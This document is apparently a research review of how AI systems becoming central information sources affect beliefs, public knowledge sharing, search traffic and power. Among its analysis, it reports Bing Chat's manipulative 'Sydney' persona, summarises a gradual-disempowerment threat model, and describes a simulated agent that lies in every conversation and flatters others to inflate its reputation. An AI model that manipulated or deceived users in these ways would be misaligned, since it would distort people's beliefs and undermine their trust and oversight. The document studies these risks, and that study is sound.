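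The results apply most directly to recommendation systems. An assistant that remembers a user's opinions and tailors its answers to them might have a similar effect, but only if those opinions reflect conversations with other people. If the user talks mostly to the assistant, its answers would repeat the user's own opinion.

### When AI errors grow

Acemoglu and colleagues' model gives the AI's errors a limited effect, since everyone ends up somewhere among the opinions they started with. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, asked whether errors could instead grow without limit as people pass them on and the AI retrains on the results. In their model, this happens when

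(1 − δ) × [α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] > 1

Here δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget each round, and μ is the share of their information that comes from AI. A filter removes a share κ of the AI's errors before they reach anyone, and α measures how much people multiply errors by repeating and resharing them.

Suppose people catch 20% of errors, there is no filter, and α is 1.2. The left side is 0.96 without AI and 0.88 when half of all information comes from AI, so errors die out in both cases. If α is 1.5, the left side is 1.2 without AI, and errors grow. It falls to 1 when half of all information comes from AI, and below 1 when AI supplies more.

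By this formula, errors can grow with AI only if they would already grow without it, because the AI passes on errors at most at full strength, whereas people can multiply them. When the human network is stable, the formula gives a required level of filtering below zero, which means that no filter is needed to prevent runaway growth. Bos and Bosi nevertheless argue that greater use of AI calls for stronger filtering in this case. The model supports their warning only if AI also makes people reshare errors more, for example by making false claims easier to produce. That would raise α, which they treat as separate from the amount of AI use.

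A constant error in the AI is a more realistic concern. Bos and Bosi also consider an AI that doesn't learn from the public and has the same error in every round. With α at 1.2 and half of all information coming from AI, people's average error settles at 77% of the AI's. A filter that removes half of the AI's errors would reduce this to 38%. So even a network that corrects itself well can remain substantially wrong as long as the AI is wrong.

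The shape of the human network doesn't affect whether errors grow in the long run, but it matters in the meantime. Errors last longer in a divided population because they stay within groups. If everyone follows a small core of people or platforms, errors that start in the core have far more effect than those that start elsewhere.

### What fixed networks leave out

Most of these models calculate how an AI affects people's beliefs once people have decided how much to listen to it, but the models don't explain how people make that decision.

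| Model | Do people change whom they listen to? | Do people change how much they rely on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | No | No |
| Rodrigo | Yes, as opinions move closer or further apart | Only in the version where they ignore distant answers |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | No | Yes, in an additional variant |
| Wu and colleagues | No | No |
| Bos and Bosi | No | No, but in an extension they choose how carefully to check information |

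Even in Rodrigo's model, people listen to whoever already agrees with them, whereas in the prestige models they listen to whoever is popular or has a good record. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' variant, the use of AI depends on social influence, but the links between people stay the same. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) lets the links vary, but the platform, not the users, chooses who sees whose posts.

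The network in these models is fixed, so popularity can't attract more users and the thresholds at which one centre takes over don't arise. An AI with a weight of 0.1 keeps that weight whether its answers are excellent or useless. The models could therefore understate an AI's eventual influence if people start using it because others do, or overstate it if people notice its mistakes and stop using it.

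Models with fixed weights also leave out what people give up when they start using AI more. In the group that gives 0.4 to first opinions, 0.5 to peers and 0.1 to the AI, the AI's share of the final average is 20%. Tripling the AI's weight to 0.3 raises that share to 43% if people listen less to their peers, and to 60% if they instead hold less firmly to their own first opinions. Studies of whether AI replaces colleagues measure only the shift away from peers, although the shift away from first opinions has more effect on belief.

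As a next step, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest letting people choose how much to rely on each AI, and they note that letting the network change is usually difficult in DeGroot's framework. One could start by combining their model with that of Bu and colleagues, in which students learn from experience and from one another how good an AI tool is. Reliance could then rise or fall with the AI's perceived accuracy.

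Even in a model that lets people stop using an AI, those who stopped would not fully escape its influence. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people can refuse a platform's recommendations, but the platform still influences them through acquaintances who accept its recommendations. Suppose each member of a large group gives a weight of 0.4 to her first opinion, 0.5 to her peers and 0.1 to an AI. If one member gives up the AI and divides its weight between the other two in the same proportions as before, the AI's share of her opinion falls from 20% to 11%. The remaining 11% reaches her entirely through other people, and she may not know that any of it came from an AI.

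## How central AI already is in gathering and sharing information

The models of belief take people's reliance on AI as given. Surveys, browsing records and counts of online posts give some idea of how large that reliance is, but they measure different things. The share of people's questions that go to AI would be the most useful measure of attention. Knowing how many people trust AI's answers, and how many have no other source to compare them with, helps in judging its influence on belief. How often users go on from an AI's answer to the original source is a good sign of how far AI controls the routes to information. The amount people still publish for others also matters, because an AI could become central by weakening the alternatives.

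Suppose Carol takes 40% of her questions to an AI, 20% each to a search engine and a colleague, and 10% each to a newspaper and her sister. The squared shares add up to 0.26, so her effective number of sources is 1 / 0.26, or about 3.8. If the AI's share rises to 80% and the other four get 5% each, the sum is 0.65 and the effective number falls to about 1.5. Carol uses five sources in both cases, so a survey of which ones she had used in the past year would show no change.

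Most surveys ask whether people use AI, so they can't be used to calculate an effective number. They show where AI use is common better than they show how much anyone depends on it.

### Where people turn to AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so every day. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives the exact share of users as 49%, up from 33% in 2024. The size of the increase is uncertain because Pew changed the question. Before 2026, it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one.

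The table adds a health figure from the US health research organisation KFF (2026) and an international news figure from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The other rows come from Gottfried and colleagues.

| Purpose | Share using chatbots | Population and date |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | About 40% | US adults, February 2026 |
| Tasks at work | 38% | Employed US adults, February 2026 |
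| Health, in the past year | 32% | US adults, February–March 2026 |
| News | 13% | US adults, February 2026 |
| News, weekly | 10% | 48 markets, published June 2026 |
| Emotional support | About 10% | US adults, February 2026 |

News is the clearest case where AI is still marginal. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people and found that weekly use of AI for news had risen from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% called AI their main source of news. It also found that social media and video networks are now the most common way to get news.

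AI plays a small role in news partly because Google chooses not to show its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search pages, for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories. Google shows links to news organisations' articles instead, but it could change that at any time.

AI plays a larger part in health information, though it is far from the main source. In the KFF poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine, compared with 32% from AI. In a second poll in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

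Many of these people consult AI before seeing a doctor. In the earlier KFF poll, 41% of users said a major reason for asking AI was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Among those who asked about physical health, 58% later saw one, as did 42% of those who asked about mental health.

These numbers also put a rough upper limit on how many people relied on AI alone. Since 29% of adults asked AI about physical health and 42% of those didn't follow up with a professional, about 12% of all adults asked AI without following up. Many of them probably also used a search engine or asked a relative, so the share who relied only on AI is lower. Of the people who used AI for health, 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment, and among those under 30 it was 38%. AI can become central for people with few alternatives even if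 they don't think especially highly of it.

AI's role in elections is harder to judge. Anthropic found that 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about voting. At that rate, someone who has 50 conversations a month would have one about voting every four months, so a fair number of voters could still be asking an AI something before an election.

General web search is the area where AI has come closest to matching an established information hub. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's search-like queries now equal about a fifth of Google's, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*. The count includes only questions for which ChatGPT searches the web, not those it answers from its training alone. The comparison is also OpenAI's own, and Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* that the source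 of the Google figure is unclear.

If Google and ChatGPT were the only two places to search, a ratio of five to one would mean shares of 83% and 17%, and an effective number of 1.4. Google has about 90% of the ordinary search market, which gives about 1.2. By this measure, ChatGPT has so far made web search slightly less concentrated. It would start to increase concentration only if it overtook Google.

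### Trust among users and everyone else

The prophet impresses everyone it talks to, but people differ sharply in how much they trust AI. In the Reuters Institute survey, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, with 44% of users trusting it and 17% of non-users. The overall figure is so low mainly because non-users far outnumber users. If one person in ten is a user, the two rates average out to about 20%.

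Trust in AI for health information shows the same split. KFF found that 69% of people who had asked AI about physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, only about a third of people who had recently used AI for health trusted its accuracy, and 34% distrusted it. Gallup's question allowed a neutral answer, which another third chose, and this may explain part of the difference from KFF's result. In KFF's poll, 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about physical health, but only 19% were very satisfied.

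People may use AI because they trust it, or come to trust it by using it, and these surveys can't show which. The Reuters Institute finds that trust and use are more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, both across countries and among individuals. It suggests this is because people come across news on social media while doing something else, but deliberately choose to ask a chatbot for news. In this respect, AI resembles a prestigious person more than social media does, since trust seems to matter for whether people consult it.

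In the endorsement model, a popular source attracts the whole population, but roughly half of Americans don't use chatbots despite their popularity. About seven in ten of these non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that they were unlikely to start in the next year. Their intentions could change, and chatbot use has grown by about half since 2024.

### How often people go on to the original

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through from a chatbot to the original news source, and 4% of all respondents said always or often. People often misread this as a percentage of chatbot users. For example, The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* puts it next to the 44% of active users who trust AI news, as if both figures were percentages of active users.

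The 4% is a share of all respondents, including those who never get news from a chatbot. About 9% of people in those 27 markets get news from chatbots, so about four in nine of these users say they regularly go on to the source. Allowing for rounding, the share is between 37% and 53%.

The figures for search engines (19%) and social media (17%) are also shares of everyone, so the comparison shows that chatbots account for few of the people who regularly reach news publishers through an intermediary. Chatbot users aren't necessarily less likely to click, since far more people get news through search engines and social media.

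People may also overstate how often they check. Shi and colleagues used US households' desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025 to count visits to outside websites that came from ChatGPT or Google.

| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that led to at least one outside visit | 5.4% of sessions | 31.1% of queries |
| Households with no such visit in ten months | 74.4% | 9.6% |

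A session can contain several questions, so the gap per question is probably even wider. But many people open ChatGPT to draft a letter or fix some code, and then they have no reason to visit a website. The table compares how the two services send people to other websites in practice, not what the same person would do with the same question.

ChatGPT also seems to replace some ordinary searches. Shi and colleagues compared households that started using it with others that started later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, then fell by about 39% of their earlier average after 20 to 30 weeks. But households chose when to start, so whatever led them to ChatGPT might also have changed how much they searched.

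A second comparison avoids this problem by using a date that OpenAI chose, February 5, 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Compared with households that had used Gemini, households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account then used it more, but their ordinary searches showed no detectable overall change. Those that had searched little before made about 36% fewer searches, while the estimate for heavy searchers was an increase, but an imprecise one. Shi and colleagues suggest that light searchers more often wanted an answer, whereas heavy searchers more often wanted to reach a particular site, such as a social network.

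### AI answers that nobody asked for

In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten US adults said they read AI summaries in search results, a larger share than use chatbots at all. Many people who read these summaries may never have intended to consult an AI.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview only 1% of the time. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

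Overviews tend to appear for longer searches and for questions, and those searches might lead to fewer clicks even without an overview. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for this and for differences between people, and the gap in clicks remained. In their model, the odds of clicking on a result for a plain four-word search are about 45% lower when an overview appears. They checked which pages had overviews by repeating the March searches in April, so some pages may be misclassified. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, also report a substantial drop in clicks in a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users.

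Counting these summaries, AI answers roughly a third of web searches on Google and ChatGPT combined. OpenAI's figure implies 20 ChatGPT queries that search the web for every 100 Google queries. If 18 of those 100 Google queries produce an overview, AI writes an answer to 38 of the 120, and nearly half of those answers come from Google. The two figures come from different years and populations, so the result is only a guide.

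The summaries also affect which sources people see. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in overviews didn't appear on the first page of results. On average, the cited sites were more credible than those results. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which covers 2.8 million results from 2024 and 2025, found instead that AI search sources were less credible than those in traditional search, and that AI answers were less varied for every category of information. The credibility findings may differ because the studies covered different dates or different ranges of AI search tools and queries, but in both studies the AI selected a different set of sources from ordinary search.

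### What people still ask in public

When someone asks a public forum why their program crashes, the answer stays there for anyone with the same problem, but if they ask an AI, usually only they see the answer. A population could therefore lose shared information even while each person gets answers faster.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is the best-documented case. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared it with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was a less practical substitute. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15.6% relative to the other sites, and the fall had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

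The questions people still post are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, posted between 2020 and 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex.

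These are shares of a shrinking total, so they don't show that the number of advanced questions rose. If the total fell by more than about 72%, that number fell too.

Han and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the loss of basic questions was concentrated in subjects with plenty of existing data, where AI models should perform best. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points in data-rich subjects and by 0.11 in data-poor ones. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size, and data-poor subjects account for so few questions that a real change there would be hard to detect.

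By contrast, on Reddit, a site of discussion forums, posts in communities that answer practical questions rose by 5.1% relative to posts in hobby communities after ChatGPT's release. The 95% confidence interval excludes any relative fall larger than 3.4%. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 practical communities, on subjects such as law, money and technical problems, with 90 hobby communities, using posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and from the same months a year later.

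Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its true effect had to be zero. Many of the results were as large as the effects that other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. For example, posts in communities for casual curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release. But posts in these communities had already been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years, so the drop isn't strong evidence that ChatGPT replaced them.

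The same test gives some reason to doubt the main result. At the earlier dates, the practical communities sometimes grew by as much as 10% relative to the hobby communities, for reasons unrelated to AI. If they had been growing that fast when ChatGPT arrived, the observed 5.1% growth would be a fall of about 4% from that trend. Even that would be only about half the 8.3% fall an earlier study reported for Reddit.

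AI-written posts could also have hidden a loss of human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki used software that detects AI text to estimate that such posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the practical communities than in the hobby communities, which is less than the roughly 5 points needed to hide a fall of 8.3%. Their main comparison ends in May 2023, when few people used ChatGPT regularly. In a later comparison covering 2024 and 2025, posts in the practical communities were up by 24%, but the cause of the rise is unclear because Google had meanwhile signed a licensing deal with Reddit and introduced AI Overviews.

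Pre-existing trends of this kind could also explain some of the fall in posts on Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that comparing it with other websites can't separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that happened only on Stack Overflow. But a slow decline wouldn't by itself explain why posts fell relative to those on similar sites within months of ChatGPT's release, or why easy questions declined first. Han and colleagues found no comparable shift in topics between 2019 and 2022. AI probably caused much of the fall, although the exact share is uncertain.

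One of the studies that Ibrahim and Zaki review, by Burtch, Lee and Chen, found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers, so subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference between the two sites. The study attributes this to people going to such communities partly for recognition and shared experience, which an AI can't easily replace. If this is right, AI takes over exchanges where people want only the answer, and human networks survive better where people also value the conversation.

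### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost readers to AI, but there is less evidence that it has lost contributors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Google made AI Overviews standard in the US in May 2024, but not in Europe until the following year. Over the rest of 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

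The effect on people who saw overviews was probably larger. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If the whole fall occurred there, it would amount to 12% to 14% of American search visits. The fall could also partly reflect other changes that affected English readers more than German or French ones, such as faster growth in chatbot use.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, gives a larger figure. In October 2025, the foundation reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024 and attributed the decline to AI, according to the Pew Research Center. This only compares two years, so it is weaker evidence about the cause. The foundation worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

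So far, editing seems to have changed less than reading. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to other articles, but its evidence of fewer edits was inconclusive. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the effects on editing in research to date as muted, but notes that AI writes a growing share of new articles. Contributors may react more slowly than readers. A fall in new volunteers could take years to reduce the number of edits, and that number could also stay steady while AI replaces human writing.

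AI can also send people towards human sources. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study by Zhang, Cui and Zhang which found that Google's overviews raised comments in Reddit communities by 12%, with no detectable change in posts. Overviews cite Reddit very often, which may bring in readers who then comment. Wikipedia is also among the most cited sources, but readers who only want a date or a definition have little reason to visit once the overview has supplied it.

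### Which signs of a dominant centre are present

The strongest sign that AI is already central is its growing control over how readers reach writers' work. Most uses of ChatGPT end without a visit to another website, and Google's AI summaries reduce visits to other sites from what was already the main search engine. Websites also find it hard to opt out of AI features. Google offers a setting that removes a site's pages from its own, and *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) reports that when Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search, used it in September 2026, its appearances in those features fell by more than 99% within an hour, even for searches where its pages still ranked first. Zyppy switched back after four weeks.

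Few other sites seem to have left by then. Of the 128,683 websites for which the study has full citation records, 99.6% appeared in an overview in the last two days of the records, which ended on September 7. More may have left since, but each site has a reason to stay as long as its rivals do, because they would take its place in the summary if it left.

AI dominates people's attention only in some areas. It has probably replaced much of the public exchange of routine programming questions and answers. In health it is one source among several, and in news it is a minor one. About half of US adults don't use chatbots. Most users regularly use only one, but many have tried others. eMarketer's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* gives Pew's shares as 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 14% for Meta AI. These add up to about twice the share of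 adults who use any chatbot, so the average user has tried or uses at least two.

Younger people use AI more. In the Reuters Institute survey, 17% of the youngest group use chatbots for news each week, compared with 5% of the oldest. In the US, 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and older. If younger people keep these habits as they age, AI's share of attention will rise even if nobody else changes.

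Of the different senses of dominance, influence on belief has the least evidence either way, because data on use and trust don't measure how far people's opinions move. To measure an influence weight, a company could give users in separate communities different but equally defensible answers, then track the opinions of everyone in those communities, including people who never asked the AI.

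## What goes wrong with one central source, and what limits it

A central AI could spread one error to everyone, erode the human knowledge it learned from, keep beliefs from changing, or serve the aims of whoever controls it. Shared error has the most evidence. An AI that served its owner's aims, or aims it picked up in training, would probably do the most harm, but the case for this risk rests more on argument than on data.

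### The same error everywhere

Advisers can often be wrong together even when only partly alike. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together on about one question in 20 million. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, this happens on about one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, on about one in 66. The person asking can't tell the cases where all 14 are wrong from those where all 14 are right.

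Real models behave more like the correlated panels. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model forecast together in a simulated market and were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, so adding the other nine did not improve accuracy. Models from rival companies also err together, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests this is because they learn from much the same internet text and similar human ratings, and share a basic design.

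Each person may still be right to choose the shared source. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to every decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

But people's errors aren't independent either. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three forecasters from the most accurate tenth of a large group were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, about 20 times the 0.15% that independent errors would produce. This is probably mostly because some questions are hard for everyone, since teammates who saw each other's forecasts were wrong together only 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams.

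Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, makes a similar point about AI. Suppose two models get every easy question right and 60% of the hard ones, and half the questions are easy. Each is right 80% of the time, so a calculation that ignores difficulty predicts that they will be right together or wrong together on 68% of questions. The true figure is 76%, even if their errors on the hard questions are unrelated. Some of the agreement between models therefore comes from differences in question difficulty. Much of it still needs another explanation, because the errors of AI forecasters correlate far more strongly than those of human forecasters.

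A shared source can also be better than separate ones, despite its correlated errors, if it makes few of them. Suppose ten people have separate advisers who are wrong 20% of the time, and all ten switch to an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. Over 100 questions each, they get 50 wrong answers in total instead of 200, but all ten are wrong on the same five questions. That hardly matters if they are asking about their own tax forms, but if they are farmers asking which crop to plant, one shared error could leave all of them without a harvest.

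When everyone relies on one source, a correction can reach them all at once, just as an error can. A common source can also bring divided groups together, as Rodrigo's oracle did in simulation, and Rosvall and Sneppen saw global broadcasting as a way to counter fragmentation. The risk of shared error therefore justifies keeping some separate checks, especially where a joint failure would do serious harm, but it is a poor reason to avoid an accurate AI.

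### Losing the knowledge the AI learned from

An AI that answers everyone's questions well could slowly weaken the knowledge its answers depend on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this might happen. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as how soon an investor will need her money. An investor who works out her own plan learns both at once, and a little of what she learns reaches other people.

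If an AI gives someone a good plan for her own case, she has less reason to study. She is better off, and so is everyone else who does the same, but they now add less to what the community knows. Nobody considers that loss when deciding how hard to study. As general knowledge shrinks, the same amount of study does less to help people make good decisions, so they study even less.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to one line:

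next year's knowledge = (1 − δ) × this year's knowledge + λ × effort

Here δ (delta) is the share of knowledge that people forget or that goes out of date, and λ (lambda) is how much effort adds to knowledge. If both are 0.1, knowledge settles at the same level as effort, with both measured from 0 to 1.

To illustrate how a collapse can happen, suppose effort is A × G² / (G² + 0.16), where G is the stock of knowledge and A is people's willingness to study, which falls as AI advice improves. This curve is invented, but it has the important property that people make little effort when little is known.

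| Fall in willingness to study | Knowledge settles at | Starting level below which knowledge runs out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 15% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0 | Any level |

A 15% fall destroys more than a quarter of the knowledge, and a 25% fall eventually destroys all of it. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that their fuller model has the same two features. When effort responds strongly enough to AI, a high-knowledge state and a collapsed one can both be stable, and once AI passes a certain accuracy, only the collapsed state is stable. Making AI more accurate can therefore help everyone at first but leave people worse off in the long run.

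The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that the original paper doesn't estimate this. Professional standards, curiosity or an employer's rules might keep people studying. People might also put the effort they save on routine questions into harder ones that teach the community more. Even the fall in questions on Stack Overflow is ambiguous, because programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where the knowledge still exists but strangers can't find it.

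Evidence about individuals is also weak. Kallel and El Louadi describe an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who had written essays with a language model later did worse without it than people who had never used one. The experiment was small and short, and it measured the writers' abilities rather than what a community knows.

Two of the model's assumptions make collapse look easier than it probably is. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats people within a generation as identical, and that each generation makes one choice and disappears. Real generations overlap, so people who learned without AI can teach those who didn't. This should at least slow a collapse, but it prevents one only if somebody in each new generation takes over the teaching.

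The other assumption is that AI adds no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also extend the model to let AI add some. Knowledge then still falls, but no longer to zero, as long as AI's contribution can't fully replace human effort. The danger is therefore smaller in subjects such as mathematics, where an AI can check new results by reasoning, than in subjects where somebody has to try things and report back, such as how patients tolerate a treatment.

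Knowledge could also become narrower without shrinking in this way. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates learners who choose between traditional methods, which cover the full range of what is known, and a cheaper AI that favours the middle of that range. When the AI was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when it had no price advantage. The learners can limit the damage by seeking out rarer knowledge, but only if they realise it is valuable.

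An AI that searches the web may make this narrowing hard to notice. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that a model's answers become less varied when it retrieves documents it wrote. The paper gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT for a list of great films and then writes an article about them. Software that detects AI text would not flag the article, because a person wrote it. But its content is the model's answer, and the model may later retrieve it as a source. Writers who all rely on Google's top results cause something similar, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

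People who notice that an answer has failed can break the cycle. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers depend on others to find things out. The paradox remained when the simulation added an AI that tracks the population's average belief, but disappeared when agents learned for themselves whenever a copied answer failed. This solution again works best in subjects where failure is quick and obvious, like programming, which is also where people have most clearly stopped asking one another in public.

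### Beliefs that feed back on themselves

If an AI and its users learn from each other, each side may mistake the other's agreement for new evidence. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this can leave a population confidently and permanently wrong.

Suppose 100 people are estimating a quantity. Each round, every person makes a new observation and tells an AI their current estimate and how sure they are. The AI weights each person's evidence by λ1 and combines it all. The people then weight the AI's answer by λ2, treating it as independent of what they told it. Each round trip through the AI therefore multiplies the weight of old evidence by 100 × λ1 × λ2.

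With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25. Old evidence that comes back through the AI soon fades, and fresh observations bring everyone to the truth. With both at 0.15, the product is 2.25. After ten trips through the AI, a mistake from the first round counts more than 3,000 times as much as it did at the start, while fresh observations have only added up one by one. Qiu and colleagues proved that beliefs almost surely fail to reach the truth once the product exceeds 1.

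Qiu and colleagues describe this as a fairly weak condition, since with 100 users both weights need only exceed 0.1. But it assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence. If the AI averaged it instead, each user's weight (λ1) would be 1/100, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI's belief more than their own. They also note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. The proof shows that double counting can cause lock-in, but having many users doesn't make it inevitable.

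In a simulation of the process that used words instead of numbers, a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model played an authority that knew only what the 100 believed. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In a debate about the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. But the simulated people received no outside evidence, and they may have converged partly because one model played all of them.

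Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of feedback in about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave 167,000 people access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. Over time, this variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. In a separate analysis, they followed the heaviest users and found that variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

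There are only three dates, so anything else that changed around the same time could explain the turns, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain of the cause. A narrower range of ideas also doesn't mean that people hold false beliefs. They might have learned what the models are good for and written about fewer things as a result.

Outside evidence is the main protection against lock-in. Qiu et al. mention two sources of it, fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion. In the scatter-plot experiment by Almaatouq et al., people who saw their results after every round moved away from leaders whose information had become unreliable. Such feedback is rare on moral and political questions, so lock-in seems most plausible there. He et al. think early intervention may still reverse such harmful effects, which would be a reason to look for them before beliefs have settled.

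### Whoever controls the source

The owner of a central AI could influence what people consider important without having it lie, by choosing which subjects it brings up. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) takes an old finding, that newspapers influence what the public considers important through the subjects they cover, and applies it to a world in which a few AI systems distribute most knowledge. Private companies would then largely hold the power to choose those subjects. Rosvall and Sneppen described a political version of this, writing that a dominating prophet could bring about "a totalitarian system" in which people barely think about anyone else.

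*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no owner or AI tried to take it. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. A state needs taxpayers, and officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. An ideology needs believers, so one that ruins its believers tends to die out. AI could do the work of all these people, and institutions would then no longer need their support. The paper gives a partial precedent in states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens.

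Nobody has to plan this, since companies, ministries and individuals would each adopt AI because it was useful or their rivals had. Using one institution to restrain another may not help either. A government that regulates what AI systems tell people, to protect them from harmful content, also gains more control over what citizens see and hear. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues hold that making each AI do what its developer intends would not be enough.

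An AI can also spread behaviour that its developer never wanted. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on an emotional and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so the text became available for training later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but the case shows how behaviour that began in one AI could pass through human conversation into others.

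*Gradual Disempowerment* relies on a chain of plausible steps and historical comparisons rather than measurements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress, which has held so far. Competition is probably a better reason for doubt, because an owner who abuses a central position can lose it. Many people who objected to OpenAI's military agreement turned to Claude. Velez and colleagues also found in an eight-week experiment that slipping an opinion into unrelated conversations did little to change minds.

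Both limits have gaps. Users can punish only what they notice, and an owner who controls which facts appear in an answer may not need to argue for anything.

### A dishonest agent at the centre

*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network would detect an agent that always lies. The network's 50 agents gossip about one another's honesty, which ranges in even steps from 0% to 100%. In each of 300 rounds, every agent starts one conversation. About half of these are with one partner, and the rest are announcements to several listeners.

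Listeners judge each message by the speaker's reputation, by how surprising the message is, and by signs of lying, which appear in one lie in ten. They then revise their opinion of both the speaker and the agent being discussed. A reputation of 0.95 means others think, on average, that an agent tells the truth 95% of the time.

The mass influencer takes the place of the least honest agent. In announcements, it praises itself to agents it considers honest, reaching five or six of them at a time, compared with about three for an ordinary speaker. In private, it seeks out agents it considers dishonest and flatters them so that they will speak well of it to others. It lies in all 300 conversations it starts, so it shows visible signs of lying in about 30 of them.

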